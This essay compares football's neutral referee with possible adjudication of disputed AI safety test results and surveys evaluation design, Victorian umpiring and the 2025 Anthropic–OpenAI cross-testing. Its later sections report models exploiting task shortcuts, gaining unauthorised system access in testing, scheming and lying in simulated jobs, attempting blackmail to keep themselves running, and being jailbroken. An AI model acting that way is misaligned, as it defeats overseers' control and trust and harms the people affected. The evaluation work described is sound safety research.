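# Football's neutral referee as a precedent for settling disputed AI safety test results

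## Disputed safety tests and the comparison with football

A safety evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or tends to do, something harmful. Developers such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google run these tests before they release a model, and outsiders run tests of their own. Sometimes a developer reports that its model is hard to misuse, an outside tester finds misuse easy, and there is no settled way to decide who is right. English football had a similar problem in the nineteenth century, when each club brought its own official to a match, and the sport introduced a neutral referee in response. Whether a neutral referee would work for AI depends on what the testers disagree about, which in turn depends on how a test is built.

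### What goes into a safety evaluation

In a safety test, testers send a model a set of requests, record what it does, and apply a rule for deciding which responses count as failures. According to Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026), the company uses these tests to decide whether a model is ready to release, which protections ship with it, and what the next round of safety training should focus on. Anthropic counts only tests of how a model tends to behave as safety tests. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) also covers tests of what a model could do if pushed hard. People dispute both kinds of test, so the wider definition is more useful for discussing disputes.

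A test result given as a single percentage depends on six choices, starting with the version of the model. A product name doesn't identify exactly what somebody tested. AAIMES Network's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a guide from an international network of government AI testing bodies, recommends that evaluators state the version, the settings and any standing instructions the model received. For models that carry out long tasks with tools, the result also depends on the surrounding software, which OpenAI calls the harness. OpenAI warns that a model may finish a multi-step task in a harness that keeps its notes and retries failed steps, but never finish it in a simpler one.

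The choice of requests also affects the result. A model that refused everything would get a perfect score on a test containing only harmful requests, so Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that also counts whether models still answer harmless ones. Testers often keep their requests secret. Gray Swan, the security company behind the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety test results, does this to keep the requests out of the training data for later models. But outsiders then can't easily check whether the requests were fair.

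The number of attempts can greatly change a result. Models don't always give the same answer, so testers may repeat each request. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes a standard measure, pass@k, for the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, that chance is 1 − (1 − p)^k. If a model gives way to a certain dangerous request one time in twenty, its failure rate is 5% over one attempt and about 64% over twenty, and both figures are correct. Gray Swan states its scores for chemical and biological misuse as the chance of a break within one attempt, so readers at least know which figure they are getting.

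Safeguards are the filters, monitors and blocking systems that a developer places around a model, and testers sometimes switch them off to see what the model can do without them. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses incidents in which Claude models, running without their cyber safeguards for testing, gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. A score from such a test is much more informative about the model than about the product the public uses.

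Code, another AI model or a person also has to mark the answers. According to Anthropic's guide, code is cheap and repeatable but can reject valid answers that take an unexpected form; AI graders can handle open-ended answers but may mark the same answer differently at different times; and human experts are slow and expensive. The AAIMES Network points out that an AI grader that counts refusals can also repeat the same mistake and so bias the whole result in one direction. *Thumb on the scale* (2026), which compares AI graders with the adjudicators who rule on moves in wargames, treats the adjudicator as the dominant player. On this view, the AI judge and the author of the marking scheme decide what the test measures, and evaluators don't report how much either of them affects the result.

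How a test is marked can greatly change its result. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, estimated how long a task OpenAI's GPT-5.4 could complete, measured by the time a human would need. Its first estimate was roughly 13 hours. According to OpenAI, human reviewers then found that some of the successes came from exploiting shortcuts in the tasks or their scoring, and once METR threw those out, the estimate for the same model and the same answers fell to about 6 hours.

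Finally, somebody has to set a threshold before a percentage can support a conclusion. Developers set many of these thresholds in their safety frameworks, the rules they publish on which test results call for which precautions. OpenAI distinguishes an evaluation, which is one particular test, from an assessment, which is the broader judgement about whether the evidence supports a conclusion. A valid result can still fail to support the claim based on it. Batalis (2026) argues this in *What Did We Actually Measure?* with the example that picking Vientiane from a list of four cities is different evidence from naming the capital of Laos unprompted.

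### An invented disagreement

In a hypothetical case, a developer reports that its model gives a harmful answer to 2% of 1,000 harmful requests, while a rival reports 18% for the same model.

Chance in the choice of questions probably doesn't explain the gap. The AAIMES Network gives the example of a model that gets 83 out of 100 questions right, where the 95% confidence interval (the range of scores to expect from repeating the test with similar questions) runs from 74% to 89%. With 1,000 requests the range is much narrower, roughly 1% to 3% for the developer's figure and, if the rival's test was as large, 16% to 20% for the rival's. So the two companies probably made at least one of the six choices differently, or one of them made a mistake or is presenting its result misleadingly. Nobody could tell which from the two percentages. Each company also has a reason to prefer its own number,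 since the developer wants to sell the model and the rival competes with it.

The case is invented, but developers do test each other's models, as Anthropic and OpenAI did by agreement in 2025. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) published Anthropic's tests of a model from the Chinese developer Z.ai and judged the model's safeguards weak. A US government testing centre separately assessed its cyber abilities. Z.ai had earlier described several layers of protection, according to *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026). This shows how a dispute over a test result might begin, though it isn't one itself, because a model can have several protections that are all weak.

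### Who runs the tests, and who could decide between them

Developers run many of the tests themselves. They know their models best and can often draw out better performance than outsiders can, but *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) notes that they have a conflict of interest when they design tests that might show their own product to be dangerous. This conflict is the usual argument for third-party evaluators, which are outside bodies that test a developer's models and report what they find. Some evaluators work by invitation. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announces that a team from METR has begun to receive employee-like access, making METR an embedded evaluator, and also names SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators. Gray Swan writes its own tests, runs them on new releases and publishes the results.

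Governments have testing bodies as well, among them the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

None of these outsiders is fully independent of the companies. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes independence as a strength of third-party evaluators but notes that they need access to the models and permission from the developers. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI wants outside assessors to allow time to fix problems before they publish. Huo (2026) finds in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that there are open questions about the state of the science and the field's independence.

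Testing a model is a different job from deciding a dispute. If a new evaluator tested the model in the invented case and got 9%, that would add a third figure without settling the dispute. An auditor checks a developer or a model against a requirement, often using tests as part of the check. She might establish that the developer ran its test exactly as its safety framework requires, which would be useful but wouldn't explain the 18%. A mediator helps the two companies reach an agreement, perhaps a joint statement that they had measured different things, but cannot impose one. An adjudicator hears both sides and decides. He might rule that 18% is the right figure for the model as the public uses it, or that neither figure can be trusted.

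One organisation could do more than one of these jobs, but "independent evaluation" does not cover all of them, even though it can sound as if it does. Having no ties to either company does not give an evaluator the authority to rule that one of them is wrong.

A few writers on AI have outlined something close to an adjudicator. *Building Trust* (2024) takes up an idea from Sven Cattell and colleagues for a panel that would step in when a model's maker contests a reported safety hazard. If the maker objected that the reporter had picked an unrepresentative sample of answers, the panel could ask the maker for data to support the objection. The panel is meant to be neutral, or at least to have good representation from the major makers and reporters. These are different standards, because a committee of interested parties can be balanced without having a single neutral member. *A Unified Evaluation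 Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (2026) would have an independent evaluator repeat a sample of tests. Disagreements between the original author, the reviewer and the person who repeated the test would go to a governing body, which would decide from the recorded evidence and log the outcome.

### The football comparison

Before 1881, each club in an English football match chose an umpire, much as the developer and its rival each bring their own test. In 1881 the Football Association added a neutral referee to decide when the two umpires disagreed. The club umpires stayed, and the referee became the sole judge on the field only in 1891. By analogy, the developer and its rival would take their results of 2% and 18% to an adjudicator both accept.

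The lesson for AI testing depends on which version of the referee is used. An adjudicator modelled on the 1881 referee would leave both companies free to test and would act only when their results conflicted. One modelled on the 1891 referee would take over all the judging from the companies, which is much more to ask of them.

Elon Musk told reporters in September 2023 that AI needed a referee just as a sports game does, according to Fox Business' *Musk says AI industry needs a ‘referee’*. PYMNTS's *Elon Musk Calls for Independent Oversight in AI Development* (2023) reports that he called for a "third-party referee" that November. He also made the point in a conversation with Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, which appears in Skeptic's *Are Governments Prepared to Keep AI Safe?*. But Musk had a regulator in mind. He talked about government protecting the public, and he expected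 an agency like the one that oversees American aviation. A regulator makes companies obey rules, whereas football introduced its referee in 1881 because two officials disagreed about what had happened. No author appears to have applied the 1881 reform to disputes between AI developers in print, so the argument that follows is offered for examination and is nobody's stated position.

### The argument from precedent

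Football had contested decisions, and a neutral official could settle them. A neutral adjudicator can likewise settle a contested safety test if five things are true:

1. The dispute is of a kind that a third party can decide.
2. The two sides can find someone neutral.
3. Both sides are under the same rules.
4. The adjudicator can see what happened.
5. The ruling binds both sides.

A referee's decision can settle a dispute without being correct. If a referee wrongly allows a goal, the goal still counts and play goes on. An adjudicator who wrongly endorsed the 2% figure might also end the dispute between the companies, but if the true rate were 18%, the model would keep giving harmful answers at that rate. Football can tolerate a fair number of wrong decisions as long as they are final. It is much less clear that safety testing can, so the argument, when applied to AI, needs an adjudicator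 who is usually right and whom both sides obey.

That makes the first premise important. A competent person with the records could find out whether the rival's grader mistook refusals for harmful answers. But the two companies could agree on every fact about the test and still disagree about whether 2% is low enough for release.

One of Anthropic's stated conditions for its evaluators is that they hold no equity in the company they evaluate. A neutral adjudicator would have to meet this condition for both sides of a dispute. The field is small, and METR has had special access for its work on both OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. That might make METR even-handed, or it might give METR a reason to please both companies.

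The third premise is about rules that exist before the dispute starts. OpenAI advises anyone who wants to show that one system outperforms another to keep the tasks, scoring and budget fixed. Doing the same would help two companies testing a single model, but one developer's advice isn't binding in the way football's laws are, and the rival in the invented case may have had good reasons for building its test differently.

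A football referee watches the match, but someone ruling on the 2% and 18% results would arrive afterwards. They would have to work from transcripts, the complete records of each attempt, and from proof of which version the testers used and whether its safeguards were on. Some of that material is dangerous to share. The AAIMES Network advises evaluators to leave effective attack methods out of public reports but allows for sharing them securely with trusted parties. An adjudicator would presumably have to be one of those parties.

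Current commitments give the last premise little support. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores one framework 25% for having outsiders replicate its evaluations, because the developer promises only to "work with" third parties where it thinks their testing necessary. A company that has not agreed to let anyone repeat its tests is some way from agreeing to accept a verdict on them. However, Musk told Sunak that the ability to see what was going on and warn the public would be very powerful even without enforcement. If he is right, the fifth premise is stronger than it needs to be. Still, the losing company could ignore an unenforced ruling and keep quoting its own number.

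## From two club umpires to a single referee, 1863 to 1899

A group of clubs founded the Football Association in London in October 1863, and it published its first laws that December. The laws provided for no officials, and Gibson and Pickford note in *Association Football & the Men Who Made It*, a history from about 1906, that this remained so for more than ten years. The two captains ran the match and settled disputes between themselves. Huggins (2023), in *Umpires, Referees, Judges and Stewards*, writes that most players in these largely middle-class clubs followed an unwritten code of gentlemanly conduct, which presumably kept disputes down. During the 1860s the clubs also began to choose umpires informally, one for each side, who ruled only when players appealed.

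Schools had used umpires for longer. At Harrow each side had one, and if the umpires were absent, the head of each side umpired for his own team. William Pickford, who wrote the chapter on referees in his and Gibson's book, thought this practice belonged to an age of innocence. He credits Cheltenham College with first adding a referee, whom the two umpires chose. But Sheffield Home of Football's *A brief history of the Football Referee* places one at Eton in the 1840s, who apparently acted only when the umpires couldn't agree. If so, the tie-breaking referee is more than thirty years older than the 1881 law.

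### Sheffield, the FA Cup and the law of 1874

Sheffield played under its own football rules, and in early 1867 it held one of the first tournaments in any kind of football. Twelve clubs competed for a cup given by Thomas Youdan, a local theatre owner. The organisers wanted two umpires and a referee at every match, and according to Sheffield Home of Football the referee's decision was final. Within weeks, after the first round, they also gave the referee his own power to award a free kick against a club that committed more than three deliberate fouls or kicks-out at throw-ins.

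Under Rule 14 of the Sheffield Football Association's general rules, which Huggins quotes from a newspaper of November 1868, each side appointed an umpire, whose decisions were final in the half of the field that his side defended. This avoided deadlock, since the two umpires never ruled on the same incident. It also meant that the defenders' umpire decided the attacking team's claims near the goal. Nachspielzeiten's *Law 5*, a year-by-year list of rule changes from a German website on football's laws, dates the Sheffield umpires to 1871, but the newspaper text makes 1868 the better date.

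The FA Cup, the association's own knockout competition, began in 1871, and its 1872 final had a named independent referee, nine years before the laws mentioned one. Huggins finds neutral referees settling disputes between the umpires in match reports through the 1870s, especially reports of the more bitter cup ties. Elsewhere people improvised, as in a mid-1870s match in Derby where, according to a record Pickford found, the players appealed to "a disinterested spectator", though he adds that such spectators are not easy to find.

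Umpires entered the association's laws in 1874 with one narrow duty. If a player broke rule 10, the opposing captain could appeal, and the umpire would then rule the offender out of play for as long as the infringement continued. Nachspielzeiten describes the task as checking players' boots. That fits the wording, because wearing illegal nails is a continuing offence, unlike tripping. In 1877 the umpires' duties grew to include handball, offside and ungentlemanly conduct, and signalling when the ball had gone out of play. They got whistles a year later but still had to wait for an appeal.

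### How an appeal worked

Under the appeal system, a foul that no player complained about went unpunished. According to Nachspielzeiten's *How the introduction of the referee influenced the rules*, the captains first tried to agree. If they could not, they turned to the two umpires, and if the umpires could not agree either, the referee, if there was one, decided.

By the 1880s the procedure was quicker. Montague Shearman described it in his 1887 book *Athletics and Football*, in a passage that appears in Leicestershire Football Archive's *Introduction to Victorian Football*. Each umpire carried a stick or flag, and the referee carried a whistle. A player's claim needed the support of two of the three officials. An umpire who agreed with the claim held up his stick. If the other umpire did the same, or if the referee agreed with the first, the referee blew his whistle and play stopped. Otherwise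 the game went on.

This was a majority vote, so the referee's power as tie-breaker depended on how often the umpires disagreed. Honest umpires with a good view would usually agree, leaving the referee little to decide, but if each umpire always backed his own club, their votes would cancel out and the referee would decide every claim in the match. As the umpires became more partisan, the referee came closer to being the sole judge, without any change in the law.

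The Football Association's mid-1880s guidance to officials suggests that umpires were often partisan. It described advising either side, or making a claim on its behalf, as "entirely against the spirit of the rules". Umpires also had to check that a claim came from a player, not the crowd. When in doubt, they were to decide against whoever had made the claim, just as a cricket umpire would give the batsman the benefit of the doubt.

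Players abused the system as well. *Football laws, tactics and kit 1885 to 1901*, from the Luton Town history site The Straw Plaiters, notes that officials gave a free kick only if somebody appealed, so a team that kept quiet about a real foul got nothing. Claiming an imaginary foul carried no risk and might win a free kick. Nachspielzeiten mentions constant shouts of "hand!" and "offside!" and repeats a Victorian referee's story about a player who had claimed a goal. When the referee told the player that he knew very well it wasn't one, the player agreed, but said he hadn't known that the referee knew, and "nothing is lost by appealing".

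### The tie-breaker of 1881

The Football Association's laws first included a referee in 1881. According to Nachspielzeiten, the Birmingham association made the proposal, and Huggins quotes the text. The competing clubs were to appoint a referee "by mutual arrangement", and his main duty was "to decide in all cases of dispute between the Umpires". He also kept the time and a record of the game. If a player behaved in an ungentlemanly way, the referee cautioned him in the presence of the umpires. For violent conduct, he could send the player off and report his name to the association under whose rules the clubs were playing. Only that association's committee could accept an apology.

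This referee was only a tie-breaker. He replaced neither umpire, and where the two agreed he could not outvote them.

The referee was also optional. The 1881 wording leaves some doubt, since it combines "shall be appointed" with an arrangement that either club could presumably decline. The 1883 laws, which the Leicestershire Football Archive prints in full, are clear. Each club "shall be entitled to appoint an umpire", and "by mutual arrangement a referee may be chosen". The 1885 laws have almost the same sentence.

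The referee's other powers did not grow steadily. The 1883 laws let him stop a game if spectators interfered, a power added in 1882, but they contain nothing about timekeeping, cautions or sending players off. Nachspielzeiten lists those duties among the additions for 1889. It looks as if the lawmakers dropped them soon after 1881 and later restored them, for reasons that remain unclear.

Many matches had no referee. Pickford remembered when clubs played "by the hundred" without one, and he had seen some of the results himself. The captains and their supporters would argue, neither side would give way, and the game would end. More than once in country matches, the quarrel turned into a fight and some of the home crowd joined in. This is one man's recollection some years later, and nobody seems to have counted disputes with and without a referee. Still, it is evidence that a tie-breaker was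 there to keep a disagreement between two officials from stopping the match.

Adopting the 1881 referee as a model would require fairly little of the two companies in the hypothetical dispute over failure rates of 2% and 18%, but the football version had two features that are easy to miss.

A referee who kept the time had to be there from the start of the match, so the clubs must have agreed on him before they knew which decisions would go against them. Two companies that look for an adjudicator after publishing results of 2% and 18% already know what they stand to lose, and whichever expects to lose can refuse. An AI arrangement that copied the 1881 arrangement would have to sign the companies up before they ran their tests.

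The referee also ruled only when the umpires disagreed. That was reasonable in football because the clubs wanted opposite things. If the visitors' umpire accepted a goal for the home side, it was probably a goal. But two companies that both sell AI models might both prefer lenient tests. If both had reported 2%, nobody would have called the adjudicator, even if the true figure was 18%.

### The sole judge of 1891

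By the end of the 1880s the laws came from an international board. According to Nachspielzeiten's *The IFAB from 1886 to 1914*, the board brought together the English, Scottish, Welsh and Irish associations and had met every year since 1886. At Belfast in June 1889 it let the referee award a free kick for dangerous play without waiting for an appeal. He could stop the game because of darkness and send off a player who repeated ungentlemanly conduct. The referee had originally settled the umpires' disagreements, but he now also had to report any umpire who interfered unduly.

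The larger change came in Glasgow on 2 June 1891, when the board made the referee the sole judge on the field. Shearman, in *The Laws Of The Game The Football Association*, prints the laws as they stood about two years later. The mutual arrangement of 1883 is gone, and every match has a referee. His duties are "to enforce the rules and decide all disputed points", whether or not two umpires have disagreed first. Two linesmen replace the umpires. They decide when the ball is out of play and which side gets the corner, goal kick or throw-in, but the referee can overrule them on these decisions.

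So it was the 1891 law that removed the partisan judges, after a decade in which football used all three officials.

Even after 1891, not all officials were neutral. Huggins notes that the clubs still chose the linesmen, who were now only assistants. Neutral linesmen came at the end of the decade, though sources differ by a year on the date. Huggins gives the 1899–1900 season, while Spartacus Educational's *The Encylopedia of British Football* and the Leicestershire Football Archive both give 1898–99 for important games. Both dates may be right if important games had neutral linesmen a season before other matches, but that is a guess.

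Appeals also outlived the umpires. Spartacus Educational dates the end of the need for them to 1891, but the text Shearman prints contradicts this. In it, the referee still awards a penalty kick "on appeal", and another law still covers what happens to the ball while an appeal is pending. As Pickford correctly records, the umpires became linesmen before the lawmakers removed the requirement to wait for an appeal. For a few years, football therefore had a single judge who had to wait for players to complain about many offences.

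The source of the referee's authority had also changed. In 1881 he was someone two clubs had agreed on. By 1891 his authority came from the Football Association, which had been running the game for 28 years and its cup for 20. A set of instructions that survives as *1891 advice to referees* told him never to forget that he was "the official representative of the Association", and that he could rely on its support. AI developers could set up an adjudicator of the 1881 kind by contract among themselves, but one of the 1891 kind would need a body with the authority to order all of them to stop judging their own tests.

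AI developers would also give up more under the 1891 model than the clubs did. The clubs lost a sympathetic umpire on the touchline, but judging its own tests is part of how a developer decides what to fix and when to release a model. A developer might keep something like the linesman's role, with its staff reporting what they saw and an outsider free to overrule them.

People who cite football as proof that neutral referees work are mostly thinking of the 1891 referee and his successors. The 1881 referee is much easier to copy, but football gave him up after ten years. That doesn't prove he failed, because the game changed a great deal in that decade and he may have suited it well enough until it did.

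### Why football stopped trusting its umpires

The laws give no reasons for any of this, so the explanations come from historians and from the order of events.

Cup competition is the best-supported cause of the move to neutral referees. Huggins argues that the FA Cup made results matter more, that the informal codes then broke down, and that the spread of cup competitions around the country increased the need for neutral officials. The dates fit his argument well, because in both Sheffield and the Football Association people first wanted a neutral official in the matches they most wanted to win. Sheffield introduced a referee for the Youdan Cup, but its general rules the following year provided only for umpires. The Football Association had a referee at the 1872 cup final but did not include one in its laws until 1881.

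Money is also a likely cause, though probably more of the 1891 change than of the 1881 one. The Football Association legalised professional players in July 1885, four years after the first referee law. The vote was 35 to 5, after a January vote of 113 to 108 had fallen short of the required two-thirds. Some clubs had been paying players before then, as the man behind Preston North End's rise openly admitted, so money may have had some influence earlier. Nachspielzeiten connects the new referee to the growing number of men who played for pay and cared most about winning, even if it took some hidden cheating.

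The appeal system made this worse because it relied on players to claim only what they believed and had no penalty for those who didn't. When a match was a pastime, a gentleman who made a false claim could lose some of his reputation and gain very little. In a cup tie with a large crowd, the gain was bigger, and a player who cared less about being thought a gentleman had no reason to hold back. The system could therefore stop working even if players were no more dishonest than before.

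Many of the old players took the reform as an insult. Nachspielzeiten reports that wealthy amateurs resented losing their say in decisions and, even more, the suggestion that they could no longer decide fairly. They now faced one man who was both accuser and judge. The referee took about a decade to win general acceptance. The same Glasgow meeting also offended them by introducing the penalty kick, which was meant to deter deliberate fouls near the goal. C. B. Fry, who played for the famous amateur club Corinthians, called it "a standing insult to sportsmen" because it assumed that players intended to trip and push each other. Some amateur goalkeepers left the goal empty when the referee gave a penalty against them.

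The amateurs' complaint deserves some sympathy, but Huggins observes that worries about violent and ungentlemanly conduct often had class implications, and football was attracting more and more working men. When the authorities saw standards collapsing, they may have partly been uncomfortable with new players who had never agreed to the old code. The informal system depended on a small group of people who knew what to expect from each other, and it did not last once the game spread beyond them.

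### The same steps in other sports

Football came late to a pattern that Huggins finds in several English sports between about 1600 and 1900. At first the two sides settled disputes between themselves. As results came to matter more, each side picked an umpire to represent it, and when the umpires disagreed, people brought in a third person who was supposed to be neutral. Football and rugby then also turned the umpires into linesmen.

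In the older sports, the pressure came mostly from gambling. Jack Broughton's boxing rules of 1743 had the fighters choose two umpires from the gentlemen present, who chose a third man to decide if they could not agree. The prize-fighting rules of 1838 called this third man a referee and required him to give no opinion until the umpires appealed to him. Football's law of 1881 was almost the same. Without a tie-breaker, horse races could end in deadlock. Owners in the north of England each appointed a "tryer" to judge the finish, and at Durham in 1733 six tryers split three against three over who had won.

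Sports followed this sequence only loosely. Cricket had an umpire for each side by 1727. Its main reform came in 1883, when the Marylebone Cricket Club, which issued the game's laws, was given the job of appointing two neutral umpires for each county match. This removed partisan judges from those matches without putting a referee above the umpires. Racing at Newmarket moved to a single judge in the 1750s. Cockfighting rules from 1754 provided for a deciding fifth man, but rules from 1792 returned disputes to the spectators. Huggins says that his selection of sports is limited and that more studies are needed.

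Rugby is the closest parallel. World Rugby Museum's *The Official History of Rugby Officials* (2014) follows the change through the Rugby Football Union's laws. In 1871 the captains alone settled all disputes. Umpires became optional in 1875, and from 1885 every match had to have two umpires and a referee whom both sides accepted. From 1889 clubs could replace the umpires with touch judges, who ruled only on when the ball had left the field, and by 1893 touch judges were compulsory. Rugby therefore added a referee to break ties four years after football did, and dropped its umpires about two years after football did. Huggins also reports an 1881 ruling that umpires should be neutral, which the museum's account leaves out.

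A dispute between England and Scotland may have caused the 1885 change. The two sides disagreed over an English try in March 1884 and could not resolve the matter. The World Rugby Museum suggests this as a possible reason, but the union's minutes give no reason for the change.

These sports did not reach the same answer very independently, so they strengthen the precedent for AI less than separate experiments would. They shared a country and a legal vocabulary, and "umpire" was already a legal word in the 1600s for someone who decided between two parties. They also borrowed from each other. The football guidance, for example, told umpires to treat a doubtful claim the way cricket would. The repetition shows that people with something at stake kept finding partisan judges inadequate. It is weaker evidence that a neutral referee is the natural remedy, since most of these sports already had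 an example to copy.

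## Which disputes a referee can settle

The argument from precedent works only if a third party can decide disputes over safety tests. That is true of some disputes but not others, depending on what the two sides disagree about.

In a dispute over fact, the two sides accept the same rule for marking answers but disagree about what an answer contains, such as whether it gives working instructions for making a nerve agent. One of them has misread the answer. In a dispute over the rule, they disagree about what should count as a failure. They may agree about what an answer says when it describes how poisoners worked in the past, and still disagree about whether to mark it as harmful. In a dispute over judgement, they agree on the answers, the marking and the final percentage, but not on whether the model is too dangerous to release.

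A referee can settle a dispute over fact by rereading the model's answers. Rereading won't settle a dispute over the rule, but a written definition might, if both sides accepted it beforehand. A dispute over judgement can continue even after the answers are reread and the definition is agreed, because it depends on how much risk people will accept, and on whose behalf.

### How football divided them

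Football's Law 12, as Shearman prints it in *Athletics And Football*, required the referee to decide all disputed points but made his decision final only on "points of fact connected with the game going on". The text is undated, but it includes the changes of June 1891 and probably shows the laws of about 1893. The words about fact may date from those changes or may have been added a year or two later.

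In 1891 the Scottish Referee, a newspaper, printed guidance for officials before a round of cup ties, which survives as *1891 advice to referees*. It told referees that their decision was final "on points of play in progress" and added, "Leave the Association to interpret the rules." This presumably meant the Scottish association, which sat on the same international board as the English one. The advice wasn't law, but it is close enough to Law 12 to suggest that the division between judging play and interpreting the rules was already common knowledge in the game.

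Under Law 9, the ball from an ordinary free kick had to touch another player before a goal could be scored. If a referee allowed a goal because he thought he saw the ball brush a defender, he was deciding a point of fact, and the goal stood even if he was mistaken. But Law 12 did not give him the final say on what the laws meant, so if he allowed the goal because he believed any free kick could go straight in, the losing club could presumably take the matter to the association.

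Questions of judgement are harder to classify. The same laws required the referee to decide whether a player had tripped an opponent intentionally, and whether rough play was dangerous enough for a free kick or bad enough for a sending-off. The lawmakers seem to have treated these as matters of fact, or at least to have left them to the referee. The association decided the larger consequences. For example, a referee who abandoned a match had to report it to the association, which had full power to decide what happened next.

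An AI adjudicator modelled on the football referee would rule on whether particular answers broke an agreed marking scheme, while other people wrote the scheme and decided on release. The newspaper's 1891 advice that referees should never explain a decision, and should stick to a wrong one "like a man", gets a match finished but would not carry over. An adjudicator who ruled that the rival's 18% in the invented case came from a faulty grader would have to show which answers the grader got wrong. Otherwise the ruling would be of little use to anyone deciding whether to trust the model.

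### Two developers test each other

The best evidence about what kinds of disagreement arise in practice comes from the exchange between Anthropic and OpenAI in the summer of 2025. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports that each company ran its own safety tests on the other's public models and that they published their findings simultaneously in late August. Both companies have long since replaced those models, so the tests' methods now matter far more than the rankings.

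OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 and compared the results with those of its own GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Anthropic tested the same four OpenAI models. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic left out o3-pro because its testing tools didn't work well with the interface that model needed. Both companies relaxed some external safeguards that would have interfered with the tests, but the models kept whatever resistance to misuse they had learned in training. OpenAI accessed the Claude models through a public interface and mostly left their step-by-step reasoning switched on.

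There were two interested testers and no referee. Each company wrote the tests, ran them and marked a competitor's product.

OpenAI first tested the instruction hierarchy, which is whether a model puts its standing instructions above a user's requests. Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 all had perfect scores at keeping a password secret. On a harder version with a secret phrase, the Claude models matched or slightly beat o3 and o4-mini. They also did best in longer conversations where the user pushed the model to break its instructions. OpenAI warned against reading much into that last result, because its testers had found the prompts by attacking particular models. OpenAI then replayed them word for word against the other models, which might have had weaknesses that nobody had looked for.

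Another group of tests measured hallucination, or making up facts. OpenAI asked the models, without web search, for details about real people and then for short factual answers. The Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the time. On the questions about people, o3 gave more than twice as many fully correct answers but also made up more. OpenAI noted that all the models do extremely well on such questions when they can search, and that its test counted a whole biography as a hallucination if one detail was wrong.

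OpenAI tested for scheming with 13 simulated jobs, which it had designed with the safety group Apollo Research to tempt a model into cheating and then lying about it. It ran each job 100 times. It found that o3 and Sonnet 4 schemed least, that Opus 4 with reasoning and o4-mini schemed more, and that there was almost no difference between the companies overall. OpenAI warned that comparison is difficult because it had built most of the scenarios to catch its own smaller reasoning models. It also warned that a few extreme scenarios could dominate an average, and that some models worked out that they were in a test, which may have changed how they behaved.

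Anthropic relied more on automation. According to learn-anthropic.pages.dev's *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, an unofficial summary of the company's post, Claude-based agents held thousands of simulated conversations with the models. Another agent investigated each model 50 times, in open-ended sessions of about 100 turns. Researchers also built scenarios by hand in which a model could blackmail someone, leak documents or deny a person medical care.

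Anthropic found o3 better aligned than its own Opus 4 on most measures. It found GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini much more willing than the Claude models to help with simulated misuse, including drug synthesis and bioweapons. Every model would attempt blackmail to keep itself running in a scenario with a clear opportunity and a strong enough incentive.

Anthropic also had doubts about its own methods. It used Claude models to summarise and score much of the output, which may have introduced bias. In most of its tests, models used tools through plain text, against OpenAI's recommended practice, which may have put OpenAI's reasoning models at a disadvantage. Some tests also required the tester to write the start of the model's reply, which OpenAI's interface did not let outsiders do.

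Neither company publicly contested the other's findings, so the disagreements worth classifying are between the two sets of results, or between a tester and its own grader. Little was at stake, because the models were already on sale and OpenAI had launched GPT-5 before the results came out, and nobody knows how the companies would have behaved if the stakes had been higher.

### A grader that misreads answers

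The clearest dispute over fact came from OpenAI's test of jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to trick a model into giving a forbidden answer. OpenAI asked the models 60 forbidden questions, each in about 20 disguises, such as translation or a misleading set of rules. An automatic grader scored how bad each answer was. At first the Claude models seemed slightly weaker than o3 and o4-mini. After reading a large selection of the errors, OpenAI concluded that most of this gap came from the grader.

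In one example, a landlord who disliked babies, old people and disabled people asked what to tell them instead of the truth. The grader passed Sonnet 4, which flatly refused to help, but failed Opus 4, which listed lawful criteria, such as credit history, and reminded the landlord to apply them equally to everyone. The grader tended to wrongly fail a response when the model redirected a request to something harmless without bluntly refusing. These mistakes affected every model but were more common for the two Claude models.

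A small error rate can do a surprising amount of damage. Suppose a model really does give harmful answers 2% of the time, and a grader catches 95% of the harmful answers but wrongly flags 3% of the harmless ones. The reported failure rate is then

0.02 × 0.95 + 0.98 × 0.03 = 0.0484, or about 4.8%.

In a test with 1,000 answers, 20 are harmful. The grader catches 19 of them but also wrongly flags about 29 of the 980 harmless answers. It is right about 97% of the time, yet the measured failure rate is about 4.8%, more than double the true rate of 2%. If the grader wrongly flagged only 1% of the harmless answers from a blunter model with the same true rate, that model would score 2.9% and look much safer.

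A third party can settle this kind of dispute. She reads the 48 or so flagged answers, finds that only 19 are harmful, and lowers the rate of harmful answers to 1.9%. She would have to read the other 952 to find the one harmful answer the grader missed, which is a lot of work to correct the rate by a tenth of a percentage point.

The way testers combine scores can magnify the effect of grading errors. OpenAI's main measure for the jailbreak test used only the tenth of attempts graded most harmful, which is where wrongly flagged answers end up. With 60 questions and 20 disguises, there are about 1,200 attempts, so the measure counts 120. If answers were graded only as good or bad, a model with a true failure rate of 2% would have 24 bad answers among those 120 and should score 0.80. The imaginary grader above would flag about 58, lowering the score to 0.52. OpenAI's real grader used a finer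 scale and its error rates aren't public, but wrongly flagged answers would still lower the score.

The same arithmetic applies to the invented case of 2% against 18%. If the developer's 2% is right, then the rival's grader, assuming it also catches 95% of harmful answers, must have wrongly flagged about 16% of harmless answers. If the rival's 18% is right, the developer's grader must have missed at least eight in every nine harmful answers. Reading a few dozen well-chosen transcripts would make either mistake obvious. If neither turned up, the adjudicator would know that misreading wasn't the main cause of the gap, and that the two companies had probably measured different things.

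Even here the referee relies on a rule about what the test measures. Opus 4's answer to the landlord passes if the test measures harmful advice, but the grader was right to fail it if the test measures whether a model refuses. OpenAI could call the grade an error only because it knew what it had meant to measure.

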